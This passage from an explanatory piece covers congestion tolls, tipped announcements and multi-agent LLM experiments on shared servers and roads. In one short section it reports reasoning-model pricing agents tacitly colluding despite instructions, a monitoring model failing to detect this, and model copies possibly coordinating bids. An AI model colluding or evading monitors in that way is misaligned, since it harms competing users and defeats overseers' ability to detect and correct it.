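The agents learned little from experience. In runs with 20 agents, the few that had a fast trip on the empty road all went back to the crowded road the next day. After a slow trip, agents switched roads only 3% of the time. When Ezaki and colleagues added the previous day's travel times to the warning, the average trip fell only to 86 minutes, and just 13% of agents took the road that had been faster.

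The agents also gave a one-sentence reason for each choice. In one run with the warning, 89% of the reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These reasons fit the explanation that Ezaki and colleagues propose, though they don't prove what produced the choices. They suggest that each agent expects the others to follow the tip and so avoids the road it names. Because all the agents run on the same model, they all make this prediction and avoid the road, which makes the prediction wrong.

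An operator that saw only the loads could easily mistake the agents' behavior for a preference for one road. In a standard congestion model, an agent that stays on the crowded road must have a private preference for it worth at least 69 minutes. But when the researchers replaced the warning with travel times at round 31, between 86% and 98% of the agents changed roads at once. A real preference would not have disappeared when the announcement changed. The switch initially moved the congestion to the other road, and the average trip in that round still took 94 to 100 minutes. In rounds 36 to 50, it took 67 to 74 minutes.

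Small changes in wording also affected the average trip time, even though the warnings all had essentially the same meaning. A more forceful version raised it to 99.8 minutes. One paraphrase of the original gave 95 minutes and another 83.

### Warning some of the agents

The warning was useful when only some agents received it. In groups of 20 agents, Ezaki and colleagues gave some the warning and the rest the travel times.

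| Agents warned, out of 20 | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 20 | 95 |

In the main experiment, 69.5% of agents that saw only travel times took the previously emptier road, compared with 3.8% of those that saw the warning. If 30% of agents receive the warning and both groups behave as before, the share taking the emptier road is $0.7 \times 69.5 + 0.3 \times 3.8$, or about 50%.

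An even split on average does not guarantee an even split every day. If $f$ is the share of agents that takes the previously emptier road, the average trip takes

$$60 + 160\left[\left(\bar f - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f)\right]$$

minutes, where $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over the rounds. The first term measures how far the typical response is from balance and the second how much the response varies from day to day. Combining the two groups' averages predicts the best proportion of warnings quite well, but it leaves out the variation. With five of 20 agents warned, the calculation gives a trip of about 60 minutes, and the actual figure was 65.

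An operator could therefore improve loads by telling customers different things, but it would first have to measure how they respond to each message, and measure again whenever they changed models.

### Other models and more reasoning

The next table shows how the tip and the warning affected other models. The results are averages over five runs with 50 agents each. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small Anthropic model, Gemini 3.5 Flash is one of Google's faster models, and GPT-6 Luna is a newer OpenAI model.

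| Model and setting | Took the tipped road: tip only | Took the tipped road: with warning | Average trip: tip only (min) | Average trip: with warning (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 56% | 4% | 65 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 69% | 26% | 67 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 58% | 21% | 62 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 36% | 19% | 68 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 5% | 7% | 92 | 90 |
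| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24% | 13% | 78 | 83 |

The warning made agents less likely to take the tipped road in every setting except GPT-6 Luna with medium reasoning (its default), which avoided that road almost completely even without a warning. Most Claude and Gemini agents also avoided it almost completely without a warning, so the warning could do less additional harm. The warning also made their response steadier from day to day, which offset much of the harm from the stronger avoidance.

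Reasoning before choosing shortened GPT-5.4 mini's trips under the warning by roughly 20 minutes, but it lengthened GPT-6 Luna's trips under both messages. Thinking about what other drivers will do helps only if the agents don't all reach the same conclusion. An operator that tested its announcements on one model could find that they backfire after customers upgrade.

Each of these groups ran on a single model, and the prompt's instruction to consider other drivers' reactions may have encouraged the avoidance. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test whether a group with a mix of models would spread out more evenly.

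### People on the same roads

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play the same game in groups of 20 for 40 rounds. Each person earned a bonus that grew as their own trips got shorter. Their average trip was 62 minutes whether they saw travel times or the tip with the warning. Choosing by coin toss would have given the same average. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

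Most of the people said that the broadcasts influenced them, but they responded in different ways. Some regularly took the road that looked faster, while others regularly avoided it because they expected a crowd. About half took the previously emptier road on any given day. The agents, in contrast, differed from one another barely more than identical agents choosing at random would have. The comparison is not exact because the instructions for people did not ask them to anticipate the others' reactions.

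Another 240 people shared the roads with agents, and every group received the tip and the warning.

| Agents, out of 20 | People taking the tipped road | Average trip, people (min) | Average trip, agents (min) | Average trip, everyone (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 83% | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 91% | 44 | 80 | 71 |

People learned to take the tipped road, which the agents almost never took. In groups with 15 agents, the five people did nearly all they could to balance the loads. If all the agents take one road and all the people take the other, the agents' trips take 80 minutes and the people's take 40. The people did not need to understand the agents to benefit from them. In groups with only five agents, people guessed on average that 63% of the players were automated, when the true figure was 25%.

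This inequality doesn't show up in the group's average. With ten agents and ten people, the average trip was 62 minutes, as good as in an all-human group, but the agents' trips were nine minutes longer than the people's. If owners bear their agents' delays, those who delegate to the most popular model could be getting slower service that makes everyone else's faster. They would then have a reason to choose a less common model, which would also help balance the loads.

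### Agents that can stay away

The agents on the two roads had to travel every day, but in other experiments agents can stay at home. Most of these experiments are versions of the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur posed in 1994 about a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. In one common version, each agent decides in every round whether to ask for one unit of a resource with room for $C$ agents. If at most $C$ agents ask, those who asked gain a point and the others lose one. If more than $C$ ask, the scores reverse.

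In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Neil Johnson uses this game to study seven agents built on very small language models. The models never read the rules. Each receives a list of how many agents asked in recent rounds and predicts the next number. A separate program, which knows the capacity, converts the prediction into a probability $P$ that there will be room. The agent then asks with probability

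$$pP + (1-p)(1-P),$$

where $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the agent's disposition. An agent with $p=1$ follows the forecast, and one with $p=0$ does the opposite. In the more sophisticated groups, dispositions change with experience, and in one version additional code sorts agents with similar dispositions into "tribes".

The simplest group overloaded the resource least often when there was room for fewer than half the agents. With room for clearly more than half, the groups with different models and changing dispositions did best and almost never overloaded it. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents, and concludes that an operator can tell from the ratio of capacity to the number of agents whether sophisticated agents will help or harm.

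This conclusion depends heavily on how he built the agents. The agents in the simplest group don't use their language models. Each asks at random with probability $C/7$, so the group's average demand matches the capacity by design. In the groups that did best when there was plenty of room, the agents start with dispositions spread evenly from 0 to 1. If their models all gave the same forecast, the average agent would ask half the time whatever the forecast was, so about 3.5 of the seven would ask in each round. That many requests usually overload a resource with room for two agents and rarely overload one with room for five. By comparison, random agents matched to capacity would overload it in 32% of rounds in the first case and 36% in the second. A crossover near one half would therefore appear even if the models predicted nothing useful.

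Overloads are rare when capacity is plentiful, but the groups with tribes left some of that capacity unused. The number of agents asking stayed around three or four even when there was room for more.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, run the same game with larger language models, which are given the rules, the capacity and the number of players. In groups of four with room for two, agents using GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Agents using smaller models from the same three companies did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the figure would have been 31.25%. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs with larger and smaller models may also have differed in other ways, such as the personalities assigned in the prompts.

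Coin tossing is a demanding standard, because the scoring rewards an agent for holding back when others overload the resource. If three agents ask in every round and the fourth never does, the resource is always overloaded, but no agent can improve its score by changing its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. In another equilibrium, each agent asks with a probability of about 65%, and the resource is overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it slightly less often than that. Their overloads may reflect the incentives more than any failure to reason, though the larger models' result is harder to explain this way.

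Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning makes agents ask at the same time. If each of $N$ agents asks with probability $q$ and the correlation between any two agents' choices is $\rho$, the variance of total demand is

$$Nq(1-q)\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With 50 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 multiplies the variance by 5.9. But correlation doesn't explain all of the results. In groups of three with room for one, agents whose prompt called them optimistic overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds, compared with 25% for agents with a cautious personality. The optimistic agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, and the overloads happened because they asked too often. Three agents that each independently asked 80% of the time would overload the resource in 90% of rounds.

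These two problems would need different remedies. Random delays or varied messages could break up demand that arrives in waves, but they wouldn't help if every agent always asked too often.

### Agents that can talk

Agents came closer to the desired number in an experiment that let them move around and talk. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more agents were inside. The agents had no assigned goal and did not know how many others were in the bar, but those inside could tell whether it was comfortable. Agents near one another could exchange messages.

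Over ten runs of 1,000 steps, the number of agents in the bar tended to settle slightly above 12. Agents inside chose to stay 76% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42% of the time when it was crowded. In one run, an agent repeatedly left to make room for others and said so in its messages.

The agents could move only one square at a time, so they couldn't all rush out together. In best-response theory, slow movement like this also reduces overshooting. Their separate memories and conversations gave the agents further reasons to act differently from one another. Takata and colleagues' experiment differed from the other bar experiments in several ways, so its results don't show which difference mattered most. The bar still ended up slightly uncomfortable, since nothing rewarded the agents for keeping attendance below the threshold.

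### Strategies written in advance

An owner who doesn't want to pay for a model call each time its agent chooses an endpoint could ask a model once for a strategy written as ordinary code, and run that code instead. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, test such strategies in groups of up to 256. They ask each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini for strategies that serve either the agent itself or the group.

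None of their three games is a congestion game, but one involves a shared stock that grows back after use. With $n$ agents and a stock of $S$, each agent can take either $S/2n$ or $S/n$. If all the agents take the smaller amount, the stock recovers fully every round. If they all take the larger amount, the stock is gone after one round and never returns, whereas a congested server recovers when the load falls.

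Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude of another user whose agents earned more. They measured welfare on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% |
| Paying for a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster that needs enough contributors | 57% | 23% |

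The externality helps explain the difference in the shared-stock game. In a group of four, an agent that takes the larger amount removes an extra 1/8 of the stock and soon bears part of the loss. In a group of 64, it removes an extra 1/128, and the other 63 agents bear almost all the damage. A small group of considerate agents can also do so well together that other users copy them.

Experiments with three or four agents may therefore make voluntary restraint look more reliable than it would be on a large server. Willis and colleagues assume that users copy success and never act out of loyalty to a product or concern for others. The researchers present their results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. Written strategies have an advantage for the operator because someone can read and test the code before it runs.

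### Sending agents different recommendations

A public tip has the drawback that every agent receives the same one. In 2015, Jakub Mareček, Robert Shorten and Jia Yuan Yu modeled a central authority that knows how congested each resource is but deliberately adds randomness to what it broadcasts. They show that this can reduce social cost under some assumptions about how agents respond. The benefit of warning only some of the agents on the two roads fits the same idea, although in that case the variation was in which agents received which message.

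An operator could also send each agent a private recommendation. On the two roads, it could pick 25 of the 50 agents at random each day and recommend the first road to them and the second to the rest. If everyone else follows their recommendations, an agent needs 60 minutes if it follows its own and 61.6 if it takes the other road. Following is therefore in each agent's interest, which makes the scheme a correlated equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues' operator also uses recommendations to support this kind of equilibrium.

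This would balance the roads even if the agents misbehaved as GPT-5.4 mini did. If all 50 agents avoid the recommended road, the two halves swap roads. If every agent follows its recommendation with the same probability, each road still carries 25 agents on average, whatever that probability is. The operator should word its messages as recommendations, because it would be false to tell half the agents that the fuller road was less crowded.

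When the endpoints differ, the operator needs to know how often agents follow its advice. Suppose it wants 67% of agents on one endpoint and recommends that endpoint to 67% of them. If agents follow the advice 54% of the time, as they did with the public tip, only about 51% will use that endpoint. If they follow it 4% of the time, as they did with the warning, 34% will.

Recommendations also can't make agents accept an arrangement if some of them could do better by deviating from it. The even split on the two roads was already an equilibrium, so advice only had to help the agents find it. In the two-endpoint example, the agents sent to B would gain by ignoring the advice, so the operator also needs a toll or a payment.

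### What these agents might do with a toll

None of these experiments charged the agents a price, so they don't show whether language-model agents respond to tolls as the theory assumes. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, describe a game that could be used to test this. The bar offers discounts when it expects few customers and raises its price when it expects a crowd. It learns from customers' past choices while the customers learn about one another. The model is theoretical, and its bar tries to maximise its own long-run profit, subject to limits on attendance, so it may charge more than an operator who wants low social cost.

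Tolls might work better than announcements because an agent can see a price before it chooses, whereas it has to guess the delay from what it thinks other agents will do. The agents on the two roads got that guess wrong. At the 47:3 split, the marginal-cost toll would be equivalent to 73.6 minutes on the crowded road and 3.2 minutes on the other.

But every agent can see a posted toll, so an agent might reason that a high toll will drive the others away and leave the road empty, just as GPT-6 Luna's agents seem to have reasoned that others would crowd onto a road named in a tip. If enough agents reasoned this way, raising the toll would attract them. An operator could check for this by raising the toll, keeping the rest of the announcement the same, and seeing whether the load on that road falls.

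## When objectives change or are misrepresented

The standard model assumes that an agent's hidden objective stays the same over time, that the agent doesn't try to influence the price, that every job has a different owner, and that charging for an endpoint doesn't change how much anyone wants to use it. An operator that raises a toll and sees the load rise knows that something in this model is wrong, but not what. Any of the assumptions can fail while the others hold, and each failure needs a different fix.

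### Objectives that change

An owner can give its agent a new task, prompt or budget overnight, or move it to a new model. The marginal-cost toll works well after such changes because the operator never used the private values to calculate it. Suppose the 100 agents' private values for A, which ranged from 0.1 to 10 cents, all fall to zero because the provider of B upgrades its model to match A's. The efficient load on A falls from 67 to 50. If the operator has posted the toll as a schedule, $(n-1)/10$ cents at a load of $n$, the agents settle at 50 without any action by the operator. If the operator has frozen the toll at 6.6 cents, only 34 agents stay on A, and total delay is 776 seconds instead of 750.

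If an operator finds its toll by trial, the toll will lag behind the ideal one when agents' objectives change. Suppose every agent's private value for A rises by 1 cent a day for a week. Once a day, the operator moves the toll a quarter of the way towards the externality it measures. The ideal toll rises by half a cent a day, and each update closes half the gap. The toll ends up about 1 cent too low, which puts ten agents too many on A and adds about 10 cents to social cost in every round. The lag equals the amount the ideal toll moves between updates, divided by the share of the gap that each update closes. Updating four times a day would reduce the excess to two or three agents, provided the agents settle within the six hours between updates.

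Faster updating doesn't always help. If private values vary randomly from day to day around a fixed average, today's load doesn't help predict tomorrow's. A toll that closes half the gap each day then causes a third more excess cost than one held constant at the right average. The regret guarantee of Jalota and colleagues covers this random variation, but not a steady trend.

New tasks can also change how much load a job creates, which no toll schedule allows for in advance. If every job on A became twice as long, A's delay would be load/5 seconds and the efficient load would be 25. The old schedule would put 33 agents there, for a total delay of 888 seconds, compared with a minimum of 875 and 1,000 without tolls. An outdated schedule can therefore still achieve most of the possible reduction in delay.

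A change in objectives does more harm to operators that learn what each agent wants. Zhang and colleagues' method infers an agent's preference from average payments over thousands of rounds. If an agent without memory preferred A by 3 cents for the first half of a run and B by 3 cents for the second, the averages would suggest that it had no preference. Bhaskar and colleagues' method never reconsiders a possibility it has ruled out, so it may already have ruled out the agent's new objective. An operator using either method would have to notice the change and then start again.

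### How stable are a language model's choices?

Recent experiments suggest that changing a model's task is enough to alter its preferences, even if nobody intends it to. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each question was asked on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before choosing.

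In one experiment the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues tested every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Changing the context had far more effect than paraphrasing the question or changing the randomness of the model's output. In another experiment the models weighed 50 outcomes against one another. Their broad ordering of the outcomes stayed the same across contexts, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

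None of these choices involved waiting for a server. If delay weights behaved the same way, though, an operator could expect agents to keep agreeing on which endpoint is better while changing how much they would pay to use it. If every agent's delay weight rose from 1 cent per second to 2.47 and the operator kept charging $(n-1)/10$ cents, the load on A would settle at 71 instead of 50, and total delay would be 794 seconds.

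Patience varies with the setting in some models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports how often 30 models chose long-term over short-term options in eight scenarios. The share of long-term choices differed by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios for some models and hardly at all for others, so an operator can't apply the same correction to every model.

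More capable models are not reliably more consistent. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports that larger models were typically more likely to stick to a decision when the prompt spelled out the values behind each option. The two papers tested different kinds of disturbance, and an operator's customers will introduce both.

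Owners can deliberately change how an agent responds to prices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), AI shopping agents became much more sensitive to price when the prompt described the user as price-sensitive. They also favoured products in certain positions on the page, and an instruction to ignore position reduced this bias but did not eliminate it. An operator that always lists endpoint A first might therefore mistake the effect of list order for an agent's private value for A. It could check by shuffling the list. Developers can also change preferences by retraining a model. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, describes a proof of concept in which retraining shifted the preferences that a leading model showed in economic games. A new model version could change the objectives of thousands of agents on the same day.

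### Agents that anticipate the price

An agent that takes one place on an endpoint has little influence over the toll. The equilibria calculated so far already include that influence, because the agent considers the toll it would face after joining. Anticipating such influence matters more when each agent chooses how much of a resource to buy.

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, measured the damage for a simple way of selling a fixed capacity $C$. Each user $r$ submits a payment $b_r$ and receives the share

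$$x_r = \frac{b_r}{\sum_s b_s}\,C.$$

The price per unit is the sum of the payments divided by $C$. Frank Kelly had shown in 1997 that if users treat this price as given, the result maximises their total utility, although the seller knows nobody's utility. A user that anticipates the price knows that a larger payment makes every unit it buys more expensive, so it holds back. It stops buying when

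$$U_r'(x_r)\left(1-\frac{x_r}{C}\right) = \text{price},$$

where $U_r'(x_r)$ is the value to it of one more unit. A user with a tiny share behaves almost as if the price were given, while one with half the capacity acts as if each further unit were worth half its true value.

Suppose a server has 100 units of capacity. A large owner values each unit at 2 cents, and hundreds of small owners value each at about 1 cent. The best allocation gives everything to the large owner, for a total value of 200 cents. If the small owners pay 50 cents between them, the large owner does best by paying 50 cents too. It gets half the capacity at 1 cent a unit and makes a profit of 50 cents. The total value is then 150 cents, with 100 from the large owner's half and 50 from the other half.

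Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the loss can't exceed this 25%. They show that straight-line utilities like these are the worst case. If the capacity and the highest value per unit are both 1, and the user with that value receives a share $x$, then the price is $1-x$ by the equation above. Small users who buy at that price must therefore value a unit at about $1-x$ as well. The total value is then $x+(1-x)^2$, which has a minimum of 3/4 at $x=1/2$. With only two users, the same analysis gives a maximum loss of about 17%.

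The theorem requires at least two users, and each user's utility must be smooth, never negative and increasing in its share. Each extra unit must also be worth no more to the user than the one before, which excludes a job that can't run on fewer than eight GPUs. The bound also holds when users need several resources at once and bid for each separately, but the rules have to change slightly to let users request a resource for free when it has spare capacity. Without this change, such a resource would leave the game without an equilibrium, because users would keep lowering their bids for it but would get nothing if all the bids reached zero.

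Servers that slow down as they fill up don't have a fixed capacity. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, study a version in which total use creates a cost instead of reaching a limit. The worst loss then rises to about 34%. Under a different mechanism, in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2006), the loss is at most a third if marginal cost rises linearly. These bounds are specific to their mechanisms and don't carry over to posted tolls.

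Owners can also anticipate one another when they design their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the choice of model, prompt and tools as a game between owners, so an agent's apparent objective is a strategic choice by its owner. Suppose two agents share endpoint X, which takes 1 second if one agent uses it and 4 seconds if both do, and endpoint Y, which always takes 3 seconds. If one owner deploys an agent that never leaves X, and the other agent is flexible and moves to Y, the first agent waits only 1 second. If both owners deploy agents that never leave X, both agents wait 4 seconds, and an operator would conclude that both have a private value for X.

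Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could restrict designs or attach payments to them. In their example of two owners bargaining over a contract, banning one tool raises the owners' combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47, although the owner who would have used the tool loses slightly. Such a ban works only if the operator controls access to the tool.

### What honest reports cost

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments remove agents' incentive to hold back or exaggerate. Here agents report their delay weights and private values, and each pays the amount by which its presence raises the others' total cost.

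If 50 hurried agents have a delay weight of 3, 50 patient agents have a weight of 1, and none have private values, the best assignment puts the hurried agents on A.

1. With all 100 agents present, the costs of everyone except one particular hurried agent add up to 1,235 cents.
2. Without that agent, the others could have had a total cost of 1,220.3 cents.
3. The agent therefore pays 14.7 cents for a saving of 5 seconds, which is worth 15 cents to it.

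A patient agent on B pays nothing. If it claimed a weight of 3 and got a place on A, it would pay 15 cents for a saving worth 5 cents. This lets the operator handle unknown delay weights, which it couldn't do with tolls based on load alone. Reports also avoid the lag of trial and error, since an owner whose task has changed can report the change in the next round.

This has drawbacks. The operator needs a full description of each agent's objective, whereas in Johari and Tsitsiklis's mechanism each user sends a single number. It must also find the exact best assignment, which can be very hard when jobs need bundles of services, and the usual shortcuts can make lying profitable again. In this example it collects 735 cents a round and can't simply refund the money, because an agent whose refund depended on its own report would have a reason to change that report. Owners may also worry that an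 operator who knows what they would pay will charge them more later.

An agent's honest report is only useful if the agent knows what its owner wants. If an agent trades off its goals differently when writing a news article than when writing a Reddit post, it could truthfully report how much weight it gives to delay and still be wrong about how much its owner cares about delay.

### One owner behind many agents

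A company that runs many agents already bears some of the delay they cause. Suppose one owner has 50 of the 100 agents in the two-endpoint example and each of the other 50 is independent. Without a toll, the independent agents all use A. If the owner sends $k$ jobs there too, its total delay is

$$\frac{k(50+k)}{10} + 10(50-k),$$

which is lowest at $k=25$. The load on A is 75, and total delay falls from about 1,000 seconds to 812.5. The owner's own jobs wait 8.75 seconds on average and the independent ones 7.5, so the owner's restraint helps the others more than itself.

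*When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives the general rule for these two roads. Each owner sends either all its traffic to the congestible road, A, or an amount equal to the total traffic on the other road, whichever is less. Two equal owners therefore together put 67 of 100 agents on A, and four equal owners put 80 there.

The toll of $(n-1)/10$ cents charges the owner for delay to its own jobs, which the owner was already taking into account. The owner therefore sends none of its jobs to A, independent agents take all 50 places, and total delay is 750 seconds. This double charge does no harm as long as the jobs are identical.

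Now suppose each of the owner's jobs has a private value of 4 cents for A, while the independent agents have none. The owner's 50 jobs should all be on A.

| Arrangement | Owner's jobs on A | Independent agents on A | Social cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 45 | 50 | 772.5 |
| Toll of $(n-1)/10$ | 20 | 30 | 670 |
| Best | 50 | 0 | 550 |

The toll brings A to the right load, but with the wrong jobs. At a load of 50, an independent agent is almost indifferent between the endpoints. The owner would gain 4 cents from each further job on A, but that job would also raise the delay and the toll for all the jobs it already has there, so the owner stops at 20. The operator would see exactly 50 agents on A and no sign of a problem.

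The operator can fix this by charging each job only for the delay it causes to other owners' jobs. If $k$ of the $n$ jobs on A belong to one owner, that owner pays $(n-k)/10$ cents for each of them. In the example, the owner then sends all 50 jobs to A, the independent agents stay on B, and social cost is 550 cents. But the operator has to know who owns each job, and unrelated owners would have a reason to share an account, since they could then delay one another's jobs without being charged.

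Owners that meet repeatedly may not need a toll. Geffner and colleagues design a strategy in which every owner splits its traffic evenly and, if anyone deviates, all switch to selfish routing for a while. They also require that individual travellers gain nothing by ignoring their owner's instructions. With only two owners, this requirement can't be met unless owners impose punishments that hurt everyone, themselves included. If the two are equal, selfish routing puts 67 agents on A, where the wait is 6.7 seconds. A traveller who always takes A would then wait less than the 7.5 seconds it would average by taking turns under the even split, so the threat doesn't deter it. With four equal owners, the wait on A would be 8 seconds, so the threat works. The strategy exists whenever no owner controls a quarter or more of the traffic, and it can't exist if one controls more than half.

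These limits matter for a broker whose customers can bypass it. A company whose agents obey it needs to consider only the other companies. If one of two such companies departs from the even split, it saves at most 15.6 seconds in total that round, then loses 13.9 seconds in each round of selfish routing that follows. Two rounds of this punishment would be enough to deter a departure if both companies care about the future.

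### Split identities and coordinated copies

An owner can also pretend to be many owners. This gains it nothing under a plain toll, which is the same for every job, but it collects more if the operator gives each account an equal refund of revenue or a starting balance of credits.

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments are especially vulnerable to owners who use several accounts. Suppose a server has two free slots. One owner has a job that needs both slots and is worth 10 cents, and another has two jobs that need one slot each and are worth 3 cents each. The first owner should get the slots. But if the second owner opens two accounts and claims that each job is worth 10 cents, the operator gives it both slots. Neither account pays anything, because the other participants' claimed value would total 10 cents with or without it. The slots then produce 6 cents of value instead of 10.

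Two separate owners could do the same by coordinating their claims. Copies of one model might do so without communicating, since they are likely to reason alike. The nearest evidence comes from a pricing simulation in *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions. Agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acted for competing firms and tended to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, even when the prompts told them not to collude. Another language model that read their reasoning could not reliably tell when the researchers had steered them towards collusion.

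Those agents were sellers, but agents on a shared server are buyers and would gain by holding down their demand or bids. If 50 independently owned copies did this together under a toll, they would act like the single owner of 50 agents and displace the wrong jobs in the same way. Checking ownership records would not help, because the copies really would have separate owners.

### Prices that change what people want

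A toll works only if it doesn't change the agents' other reasons for choosing an endpoint. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a case in which a charge seems to have changed those reasons. The study covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents arrived late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for a delay of ten minutes or more, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

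| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The rise took several weeks, as if the parents were testing what they could get away with. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave them information. The original contract didn't say what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their place. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Another explanation, which the paper's title suggests, is that parents had felt obliged to be punctual and now felt that they were buying a service.

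*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres and tracked each family. Late arrivals again rose when the fine was introduced and rose further after it ended. The families that had been late most often at the start increased their delays the most. Both field studies come from the same researchers. In later survey experiments by others, people asked to imagine this situation said they would be late less often under a fine and would return to their old habits once it ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but the effect is clearly not universal.

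A similar change could cause a small toll to increase the load on A. Suppose all 100 agents in the two-endpoint example have instructions to leave A free for urgent work, which has the same effect as a private value of −3 cents for A. Without a toll, 70 of them use A. If the operator introduces a 2-cent toll and owners drop the instruction because they are now paying, the load rises to 80. If the operator then removes the toll and owners don't restore the instruction, the load rises to 100. A 5-cent toll, which charges the full externality, would still split the agents evenly, so the operator would do better to charge that or nothing.

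No direct evidence shows this happening in AI agents. The nearest test is in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), where four simulated players could contribute tokens to a common pool over ten rounds and then pay to penalise one another. The option to penalise raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32. The study also tested the penalty under the names "deduction", "fee", "points" and "punishment", and attributes the fall in the models' contributions to the penalty's cost, not its name. If the models treated a fee as permission, the name should have mattered. But nobody removed the penalty to see whether the models returned to their earlier behaviour.

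Mentioning incentives can still influence what models choose. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) offered five older models a choice between two tasks and attached a short message to one of the tasks. The models were more likely to choose a task if the message promised $1,000 or threatened punishment. They don't seem to have treated the threat as a reason to avoid the task. Neither message consistently improved their performance.

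A model that starts each job afresh can't remember an old fine, but an agent with stored notes could, and so can the people who write the agents' instructions. If an operator replaces a vague fair-use policy with a posted fee, owners may tell their agents to use as much as they can pay for. The day-care effect would then appear in the loads even if the models were immune to it.

### A test for fixed objectives

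To check whether its agents' objectives are fixed, an operator can raise the toll on A in steps, lower it in the same steps, and record the load each time the agents settle. This check works if each agent uses one endpoint, the set of agents stays the same, and delays never fall as load rises.

With fixed objectives, raising the toll on A alone can't increase the load there. If it did, A would be slower and more expensive than before, while B would be no slower. An agent that had preferred B would then have even more reason to stay on it, so nobody could have moved to A. For the same reason, returning to an earlier toll has to bring back the earlier load, give or take one agent. Neither result held at the day-care centres, where lateness rose after the fine was introduced and didn't return to its earlier level when the fine was removed.

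| Settled loads that the operator sees | Can fixed objectives explain them? |
|---|---|
| The load on A falls or stays the same when its toll rises | Yes, always |
| The load on A rises when only its toll rises | No |
| An earlier toll returns but the load on A is clearly different | No |
| The load changes after a rewording that contains no new information | No |
| With three endpoints, the load on B falls when A's toll rises | Yes, if delay weights differ |

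In the last case, patient agents might leave A for C, and hurried agents on B might then move to the emptier A.

The first row of the table limits what the operator can learn. If no agent minded waiting, each would use A exactly when its private value for A exceeded the toll. Some set of fixed private values would then reproduce any series of loads that never rises with the toll, so no such series can show that objectives changed. The operator can rule out more if it knows that every agent has a delay weight of at least 1 cent per second. In that case, a 1-cent rise in the toll can't remove more than ten agents from A, because a larger drop would shorten the wait by more than a second and make A better for everyone than it was before the rise.

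Several of the problems described above pass the test. An agent that always acts as if its private value were 6 cents instead of 3 looks like an honest agent with a value of 6. The owner of 50 agents without private values also passes. As a fixed toll on A rises from zero to 5 cents, the load falls steadily from 75 to 50, just as it might if 100 separate owners had different private values. If each agent changes the values of all its options equally, the loads stay the same.

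Ordinary fluctuations in load can also look like a failure. If the load varies independently by about four agents each round, an average over 16 rounds is accurate to about one agent, so a difference of five between two such averages is unlikely to be chance. The operator should keep the toll constant for a comparison group, as the day-care researchers did, because new customers or a new model release could change the loads during the test.

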